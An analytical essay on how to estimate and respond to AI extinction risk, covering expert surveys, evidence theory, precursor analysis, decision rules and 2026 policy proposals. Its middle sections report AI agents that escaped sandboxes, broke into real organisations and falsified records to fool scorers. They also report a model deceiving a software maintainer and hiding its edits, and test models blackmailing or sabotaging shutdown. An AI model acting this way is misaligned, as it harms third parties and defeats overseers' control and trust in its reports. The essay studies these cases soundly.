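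They suspect that the published figures are too high for other reasons too. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and someone who believes that can easily imagine it going wrong. In parts of the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the related complaint that scientific claims start to resemble religious arguments if they can't be disproved.

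Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They think a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, and they count a probability that nobody can explain as such a belief. They prefer forecasts of economic effects or of particular AI abilities, which people can check, and policies that would do some good even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

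Their criticism of the numbers is largely convincing. The mathematics holds for any rare event, and the surveys seem to measure opinion more than risk. But the critics give little attention to reasons why the forecasts might be too low. They argue that those who want restrictions must carry the burden of proof, but that principle isn't evidence that the danger is small.

### The number that remains

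Even if a government ignores every estimate of the risk, its decisions can imply one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. A government that compares costs with expected benefits should reject the rule only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below one in 10,000. Officials who reject it because "nobody knows the probability" are acting as if the probability were below that.

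The reply is right that officials need to know which side of a threshold they are on, but a survey whose middle half of answers runs from 1% to 25% may not be a trustworthy guide even to that. Officials may also reject a rule for reasons unrelated to how likely it is to be needed, such as doubting that it would work.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving a number when they remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold for optimism of roughly 0.015%. One of their readers asked how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse if the risk is so uncertain. The reader accepted that policies should be worthwhile even if the risk is tiny, and asked whether they shouldn't also be worthwhile if it is large.

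A low forecast can also be a poor argument against regulation. A reader of Hanania's essay pointed out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict the most dangerous systems. If a forecaster says 1% because she expects strict rules, a government that cites her estimate as a reason to make none has misunderstood it. Most of these surveys don't specify what respondents should assume governments will do in the meantime.

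A high estimate also doesn't lead to an obvious policy. About half of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. But when AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They agreed much more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

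### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks that a single probability hides the most useful information, which is how much of the estimate rests on evidence. He uses evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that separates ignorance from randomness, and explains it with the example of a die.

Someone has seen three of the die's six sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls her belief. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If she has to name a probability, she might assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones she has seen and say 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the three sides she hasn't seen, and it would close if she looked at them.

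Lohn represents an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for a catastrophe (*C*), the evidence against one (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). Two experts can give the same probability of 25% even if one reports much more ignorance than the other.

| | *C* (belief) | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
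|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Two experts can both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% for different reasons. The first thinks she understands the danger completely, and that the outcome is like the roll of a die with catastrophe on a quarter of its sides. The second has almost no evidence either way, and her 25% comes from dividing one tiny number by another. She can hardly rule a catastrophe out, but she has very little reason to expect one.

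The difference matters most when new evidence arrives. Suppose each expert learns something that raises *C* by 0.001. The first expert has to take that 0.001 from *N*, so her probability rises from 25% to 25.1%. The second can take it from *I*, so her probability rises from 25% to 0.002/0.005, or 40%. A government that heard only "25%" from both couldn't know that one estimate was nearly fixed and the other might change greatly after a single good experiment.

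Lohn also shows that the concerned group and the skeptics could in principle have had the same belief in a catastrophe, even though their probabilities were 250 times apart. If *C* were 0.0005 for both, an *N* of 0.4995 would give the skeptics' 0.1%, and an *N* of 0.0015 would give the concerned group's 25%. The two groups would then have disagreed only about how much evidence there is that AI will be safe. The reasons they gave suggest that their beliefs in a catastrophe did differ, but nobody asked the questions that would have shown by how much.

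He therefore proposes a modest change. Officials would still ask experts for a probability, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The method is harder to apply when officials want to combine several experts' opinions. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, neither has any evidence of safety, and their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, they agree on catastrophe 3% of the time (0.15 × 0.20) and on safety 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80). One standard rule ignores the cases where they contradict each other, which gives a combined belief of 3/71, or about 4%. Both calculations assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is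 doubtful when they have all read the same papers. Lohn suggests a form of averaging for such cases.

He admits that different rules can give strange results and that experts would still be guessing, but at two or three numbers instead of one. They have also had much less practice judging belief than probability. A high plausibility is also easy to get, since any danger that nobody has studied will score close to 1.

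## Safety tests and real incidents as early evidence

Experts who know little about superintelligence can learn something from weaker AI systems, by testing them or by studying cases where they went wrong. Before 2026, most evidence about AI agents exceeding their instructions came from tests, but in the summer of 2026, agents exceeded their instructions on other people's computers.

### What incident databases count

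The AI Incident Database, probably the best-known public list, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI, such as scams with cloned voices and crashes of self-driving cars. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Most did not involve an AI system escaping human control, so the total is little help in judging the risk of extinction.

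IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a narrower list by the security company Manifold. By 30 October 2026, the list contained 59 publicly reported cases of agents taking harmful actions their operators hadn't intended, all between July 2025 and September 2026.

Other totals use different units. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These figures are not directly comparable, because a single incident can involve hundreds of agents or several victims.

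Even within one list, a rising count of incidents can mean that people are using AI more, reporting more or suffering more harm. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks in one year and cause 40 incidents, of which companies report half. The next year the agents carry out two million tasks and cause 60 incidents, and companies report them all. The published count triples from 20 to 60, but the true number of incidents rises by only half, and the rate per million tasks falls from 40 to 30. The rate is a better measure of how safe the agents are, but the number of incidents matters more to the people harmed.

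Reporting increased in 2026. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports OpenAI released under a new disclosure framework. Disclosure delays also distort the count, usually making the most recent months look safer than they were. In Manifold's list, the median time from an incident's first action to its disclosure was 70 days, so many incidents from September were probably still missing at the end of October.

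### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another and no internet access, but they got round both restrictions. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They took passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. The attack didn't affect OpenAI's customers.

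Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

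Many of the agents on the board had tasks that errors in the test had made impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to reject any answer they hadn't reached by the intended route. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without the attack.

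Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI got an alert about its own agents on 19 July, connected them to the attack the next day and stopped the evaluation. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model that was mainly responsible.

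OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a shared server as a message board, but advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the server, so they shut it down and made repairs. Testing resumed two days later. NASA's managers had similarly kept flying the Shuttle after finding eroded seals.

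### Three more cases

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

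In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the public registry's security removed it. The third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic says the affected organisations hadn't noticed any of this activity.

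The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a higher rate in a much smaller sample. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the worst sequence, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained the project, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no real-world harm.

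The two rates, about one run in 23,500 at Anthropic and one in 12 at AISI, aren't comparable, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and also counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The differences between models in AISI's exercise are more informative. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in one of 35. The other five models didn't overstep in any of their 44 combined runs, although by the rule of three their average rate could still be as high as about 7%.

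In the Medicare case, TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI had given the agent the routine research task of finding public statistics on how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When the agent couldn't get the figures through the normal route, it found a way into a non-public part of the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, though nobody had asked it to attack anything. It accessed internal files but no individual patient records.

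Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI later discovered it while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted at a parliamentary hearing in October that its first responses "fell short". By then the number of Australian government sites involved had reached at least five.

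### What the incidents show

After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". The risk is now indisputably real, and the later cases make an industry pattern more likely, though the agents in all these cases ran on models from just two companies. The Medicare case also weakens the defence that agents attack real systems only because someone has told them to practise hacking.

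The incidents are the best real-world evidence so far for instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for most goals. The agents at OpenAI gathered passwords, administrator rights and outside computing power because these might help with a test. But they showed little sign of self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the others.

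This cooperation counts against LeCun's hope that AI systems will protect people from other AI systems. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that doing so was unethical and outside their task. LeCun could fairly reply that these agents ran on closely related models, and that a system built for defence might behave differently.

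Nothing in these accounts suggests a wish to harm humanity. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would not have chosen. Anthropic, which has an interest in saying so, also said it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

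The agents' lack of malice is only mildly reassuring, because the argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction doesn't depend on malice. The argument does require lasting goals, though, and these agents' goals lasted only as long as the tests. Pessimists and optimists could both have predicted that agents would overreach while trying to finish a task, so these incidents do little to show who is right about superintelligence.

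Timnit Gebru objects to the word "rogue". She wrote on LinkedIn that the press was discussing the models and "not what OpenAI just did" (The National, 2026). She is right that people switched off the safeguards, set impossible tasks and let the tests continue after an alert. But a company can be careless with a system that is also dangerous.

The incidents also fall well short of showing that AI could win a conflict with humanity. Several of the break-ins relied on weak passwords and other basic failings, and Hugging Face shut the agents out while they were still trying to get further in. California's phrase "loss of control" is too strong if it means that nobody could stop the agents, because OpenAI and AISI both stopped them soon after realising what was happening. It is more worrying that OpenAI took so long to realise it. AI systems may still lack the abilities that loss of control would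 require, as the International AI Safety Report judged in early 2026, but hundreds of agents working together for days without their developer noticing is a step towards it.

Nobody has established whether the agents would have done something worse if that had helped them. The Decoder reports that METR wants every investigation of such an incident to cover this question. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack didn't cover it because it wasn't among the seven questions OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

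### Tests in the laboratory

Researchers can study misbehaviour before an accident happens by building a scenario in which it would help an AI system reach its goal, and watching what the system does. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. One test put each model in charge of email at a fictional company, where messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and an OpenAI model did so in 80%.

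Such a scenario shows that a behaviour is possible, and researchers can change one detail at a time to find out what causes it. This is much harder after a real incident. Wijk and colleagues could read the records of the Hugging Face attack but couldn't question the model that carried out most of it. But Anthropic's scenario can't show how common the behaviour would be in ordinary use, because the company deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals.

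Critics call these tests contrived. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only seven of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in their tests once the instructions made clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the task. The apparent self-preservation may have been confusion about priorities, although Palisade later found some models that resisted despite explicit instructions. Also in 2025, researchers at AISI itself compared studies of scheming AI to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists read too much into striking anecdotes.

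The incidents of 2026 weaken this objection but don't remove it entirely. Nobody had scripted an agent to invent people and deceive a volunteer. In some of AISI's runs, however, a faulty prompt made it seem that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. In others, an agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently as a result. In a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it said it was being tested. Suppose a system misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it spots four tests in five, researchers will see misbehaviour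 in only 1% of their runs, a fifth of the true rate. Better training may not help if it partly teaches the model to spot tests. When OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained o3 not to act covertly, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which could account for some of the improvement.

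Mistaking a real environment for a simulation is dangerous too. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. If developers keep telling models that nothing in a test is real, some models may start to dismiss evidence that a situation is real.

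Researchers also depend on accurate records of what an agent did. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents had made the record show something other than what they had run. All the examples they found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators admit that they could have missed more sophisticated cases. They also say they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts because there was too much for three people to read.

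### Near misses as evidence

Nuclear regulators learn from precursors, which are failures that could have led to accidents. The panel that criticised Rasmussen's reactor study in 1978 also recommended analysing them, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme to do so the next year. Analysts take a real failure and calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. Suppose one of a reactor's two backup generators breaks down. If the other fails to start one time in 50, and operators fail to restore power in time one time in ten, the breakdown had a one in 500 chance of leading to a meltdown.

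In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The reactor had released no radioactive material, so a count of accidents would have missed the event. Analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance that the damage would have led to core damage at about six in 1,000, which made the event one of the most serious accident precursors on record.

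Combining a year's results gives an estimate of the yearly risk. Suppose an analyst counts five AI precursors a year and gives each a one-in-1,000 chance of having become an existential catastrophe. The risk is then 1 − 0.999<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.5% a year. The table shows how this estimate changes if either number is wrong.

| Chance that all the remaining barriers fail | Yearly risk with 5 precursors | Yearly risk with 50 precursors |
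|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0005% | 0.005% |

The number of precursors is uncertain. Manifold's 59 incidents come to about 47 a year, but an analyst could reasonably exclude most of them as too minor. A tenfold error in the count changes the estimated yearly risk by at most a factor of ten, while the estimated chance that the remaining barriers fail could be wrong by a factor of thousands. None of the 59 incidents became a catastrophe, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% per incident for that chance. With five precursors a year, the yearly risk could therefore be anywhere from zero to 23%.

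Nuclear analysts can estimate risk much better because they know how often generators fail and what has to happen before a core melts. Nobody has comparable figures for the barriers between an AI agent breaking into a company and human extinction. The next model may also be better than the last at getting past those barriers, a problem nuclear analysts don't face with generators.

Precursor analysis is more useful for smaller disasters. AISI wrote that in several of its cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert. Researchers could measure that margin by offering volunteers harmless imitations of malicious code and counting how many they accepted. If volunteers accepted one in 20, and agents made 100 attempts a year, about five would succeed. That would give an estimate of how often agents could get malicious code into public software, which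 many companies would want to know whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

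## Ways to decide without a track record

Governments have to decide what to do about superintelligence before anyone can measure the danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may commit itself to measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

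Regulators can easily act too early or wait too long. An early law might cover only AI models whose initial training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues found that developers increasingly improve models after that stage, so such a law could soon miss some of the most capable ones. Britain waited too long with asbestos. Its doctors had linked the dust to a fatal lung disease by 1930, but the country didn't ban every kind of asbestos until 1999.

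In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He wants a pause now because he expects the most basic disputes about AI safety to stay open until it is too late to change course.

He doesn't claim that his figure is precise. The Ukrainian news site Glavred, citing the British *Express*, reports that he used to put the risk somewhere between 10% and 90%, felt unable to narrow it down, and decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. Geoffrey Hinton has also given a figure of 50%, "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number", as quoted by Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*

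The middle of a range is only as reliable as its ends, and someone who started with 0.1% to 20% would get about 10% by the same method. But Irving's case for acting doesn't depend on the 50% figure, because a 10% risk of extinction would be alarming enough. His prediction that the disputes will stay open is probably right about the largest one, whether people could control a superintelligence, but it is less convincing about smaller ones. In 2026, for example, people learned that AI agents would break into real organisations without anyone telling them to, which nobody could have shown a year earlier.

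### Four rules for the same choice

Suppose a government has four options. It can let companies build superintelligence at full speed, make them go slowly and stop at signs of trouble, pause the work until researchers know how to control the result, or ban it permanently. Nobody knows whether superintelligence will be easy or hard to control.

The scores in the table are invented. A score of 100 stands for all the benefits superintelligence could bring, 0 for a world without it, and −500 for extinction. If control is hard, developing at full speed kills everyone, developing slowly has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and pausing has a 1% chance, because people might end the pause too soon. An option's regret is the gap between its score and the best score available in the same circumstances.

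| Option | Score if control is easy | Score if control is hard | Largest regret | Expected value at a 1% chance that control is hard | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −500 | 500 | 94 | 40 | −200 | −440 |
| Slow development | 80 | −50 | 50 | 78.7 | 67 | 15 | −37 |
| Pause | 40 | −5 | 60 | 39.6 | 35.5 | 17.5 | −0.5 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

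An option's expected value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its probability. Slow development at a 10% risk has an expected value of 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 50, or 67. Full speed is the best option at a 1% risk, slow development at 10%, a pause at 50% and a ban at 90%. Anyone who accepts Irving's range should therefore reject full speed, but can't tell which of the other three to choose. Full speed stops being the best option at about 4%, so with these scores the disagreement between optimists and pessimists affects which option is best.

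The usual objection to expected value is that very large losses can outweigh everything else. If extinction scored −50,000 because it would also prevent future generations, slow development would beat full speed at a risk of only 0.04%. If the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> people, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them would equal an expected loss of 10 million lives, and a government could justify almost any sacrifice to remove a danger that someone had merely imagined. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments have to prioritise, and don't worry much about alien invasions. The objection is a good reason not to base costly policies on tiny probabilities, but it hardly applies to Irving, whose lowest figure is 10%.

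One rule is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule favors the ban, the only option in the table that can't end in extinction. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a person who lived by this rule would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. The rule also doesn't help if someone might break the ban, because extinction is then the worst outcome of all four options.

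To minimise regret, the government would choose slow development, whose largest regret is 50. This rule needs no probabilities either, and it counts lost benefits as well as disasters. Its weakness is that adding an option nobody wants can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose someone proposes a ban combined with a very expensive research programme. This scores 20 if control is hard, because the research might solve the problem, and −100 if control is easy, because the money is wasted. Its largest regret is 200, so nobody would choose it. But the best score if control is hard is now 20 instead of 0, which raises the largest regret of slow development to 70. The largest regret of the pause is still 60, so the government would now choose the pause.

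A precautionary rule forbids anything that might cause irreversible harm until its proponents have shown that it is safe enough. A government that followed this rule would probably choose the pause, which it can end later. A ban would be safer still, but it would give up the benefits permanently.

Precaution can do harm by delaying benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent one death in 20, each year of delay would mean 3 million preventable deaths. Precautions can also cause harm directly. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it burned more coal than it otherwise would have. Precaution is easier to justify for extinction than for job loss, because a government can still help people who have lost their jobs.

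### How much risk economic growth could justify

The scores in that table are arbitrary, but economists can estimate how much money people would give up for a lower risk of dying. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) used such estimates to work out how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. The *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

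In Jones's basic model, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* for each year that the AI runs, and the chance of extinction is δ a year. After *T* years, each person consumes *c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, where *c*<sub>0</sub> is the starting level, and humanity has survived with probability *e*<sup>−δ*T*</sup>. People should keep the AI running as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Economists put the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6.

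Suppose the AI produces growth of 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. For each person, another year of that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption (1% × *v*, where *v* is 6). The gain is 10%, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive, so *v* rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

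How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years the AI should run | How many times richer people become | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
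| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, running the AI for the first year costs 12% of consumption and adds only 10%, so people should never switch it on, whatever γ is. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". With γ at 1, moving from 1% to 2% changes the advice from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all.

When γ is 2, well-being can rise at most a sixth above its present level, so even infinite wealth could justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. Jones finds an exception for medicine, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. Someone who expects to live 40 more years, and cares only about the expected number of years, would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death if the AI would otherwise give her 80.

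Even people who agreed on every figure would disagree about how much risk to accept, because, as Jones notes, the poor have more to gain from higher consumption. With γ at 1, the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7%, while someone who consumes a tenth as much should accept up to 2.7%. The model also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. If the owners of the machines received nearly all of it, as they could in the economic models of full automation, most people would face the same danger for almost no benefit and should accept almost no risk. How much extinction risk to take therefore depends partly on who gains when machines replace workers.

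The basic model also leaves out the option of waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to Jones's analysis. After a correction to its code in August 2025, its results include cases where some pause is best.

### Agreeing in advance when to act

Governments and companies can also agree now on what they will do if a test result or statistic crosses a certain threshold, or if a certain kind of incident occurs. People in AI policy call these if-then commitments. Their great advantage is that people can agree on them without agreeing on how likely the danger is. A sceptic who is sure that no AI system will ever resist shutdown outside a test loses nothing by promising to stop if one does.

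Governments already use this method for unemployment. In the United States, the Extended Benefits programme lets people claim unemployment benefits for longer when joblessness in their state passes a set level. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households whenever the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Unemployment rose that much in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Under her plan, the government would have spent some money on this false alarm, but it could have stopped paying once the mistake became clear.

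A government worried about AI could use a similar threshold to decide when to fund retraining or replace part of workers' lost wages. The national unemployment rate might miss graduates who settle for worse jobs, so the government could also track employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Because job losses would probably build up gradually, even a late response would help most people.

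A trigger for action against extinction risk would have to work before the harm occurred. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and researchers know the level at which people would lose control. A government that needs three years to pass a law would have to start when the ability was at 1/512 of that level, because it would double nine times in the meantime. Few voters would support drastic action against a system that looked so harmless. If the law already existed and officials could enforce it within a month, they could wait until the ability reached 84% of that level. Agreeing in advance therefore lets a government act much later, but only if researchers know the dangerous level and can measure how close a system is to it. They don't know the level, and measurements are unreliable when a model can recognise a test.

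An incident could instead trigger action. Garton Ash describes a paper from the British think tank Chatham House which argues that global coordination on AI will take a major crisis. He thinks this is too optimistic and fears that even an AI equivalent of Hiroshima wouldn't bring countries together. If extinction came suddenly, there might be no smaller disaster first. Even a clear warning needs someone obliged to act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alert but let the test continue, and two weeks later the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

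Companies also need to be able to stop when a trigger is reached. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano argues that companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later. His argument is a sensible answer to anyone who would rely on triggers alone, because a company with poor security might promise to stop training a model and then find that someone had already stolen it.

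Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Senator Bernie Sanders's office complained that major AI companies have said they would pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but have done nothing meaningful to back this up, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic has since weakened that complaint by delaying its next model, but the company made that decision itself, and no outsider could have enforced it.

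### What people were proposing in December 2026

In 2025, signatories of a Future of Life Institute statement called for a prohibition that would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. That condition makes the proposal precautionary. The statement has no legal force.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, which is closer to avoiding the worst case. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve their company.

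The bill's ban could take effect well before AI reaches superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what most people mean by AGI. The government now uses the term even more loosely. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The order doesn't change any law, but it told officials to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

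The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control in 2027, and Common Dreams reports that Sanders has asked the new majority to pass both the ban and the pause. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the Associated Press predicts that Democrats will struggle to legislate as fast as AI changes, although some sceptical Republicans might help. Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

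Dario Amodei's proposal resembles "slow development" in the table. In September he and other industry leaders supported a coordinated slowdown, and on 30 November he asked for a federal law requiring one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. Outsiders would test the models, a regulator could block a release, and independent assessors would work inside the companies. Congress has not passed such a law.

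Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay of its next model past January if the company's security hasn't improved enough by then. This is a kind of trigger, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the condition, and its smaller research projects continue. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days before he published the plan. Investors might welcome rules that a rich company can afford but a new rival can't, though the delay does slow Anthropic down.

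Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, would rather make society resilient than pause development. They favour measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They oppose burdensome restrictions based on a speculative danger, and Normal Tech gives limits on openly released models as an example. Most of the measures they favour would leave little to regret if superintelligence never arrived. No single bill contains the whole approach, but governments can adopt parts of it separately. The approach would work well against a disaster that society could recover from, such as an attack on a power grid. If a superintelligence turned out to be hard to control, it would give much less protection than a pause.

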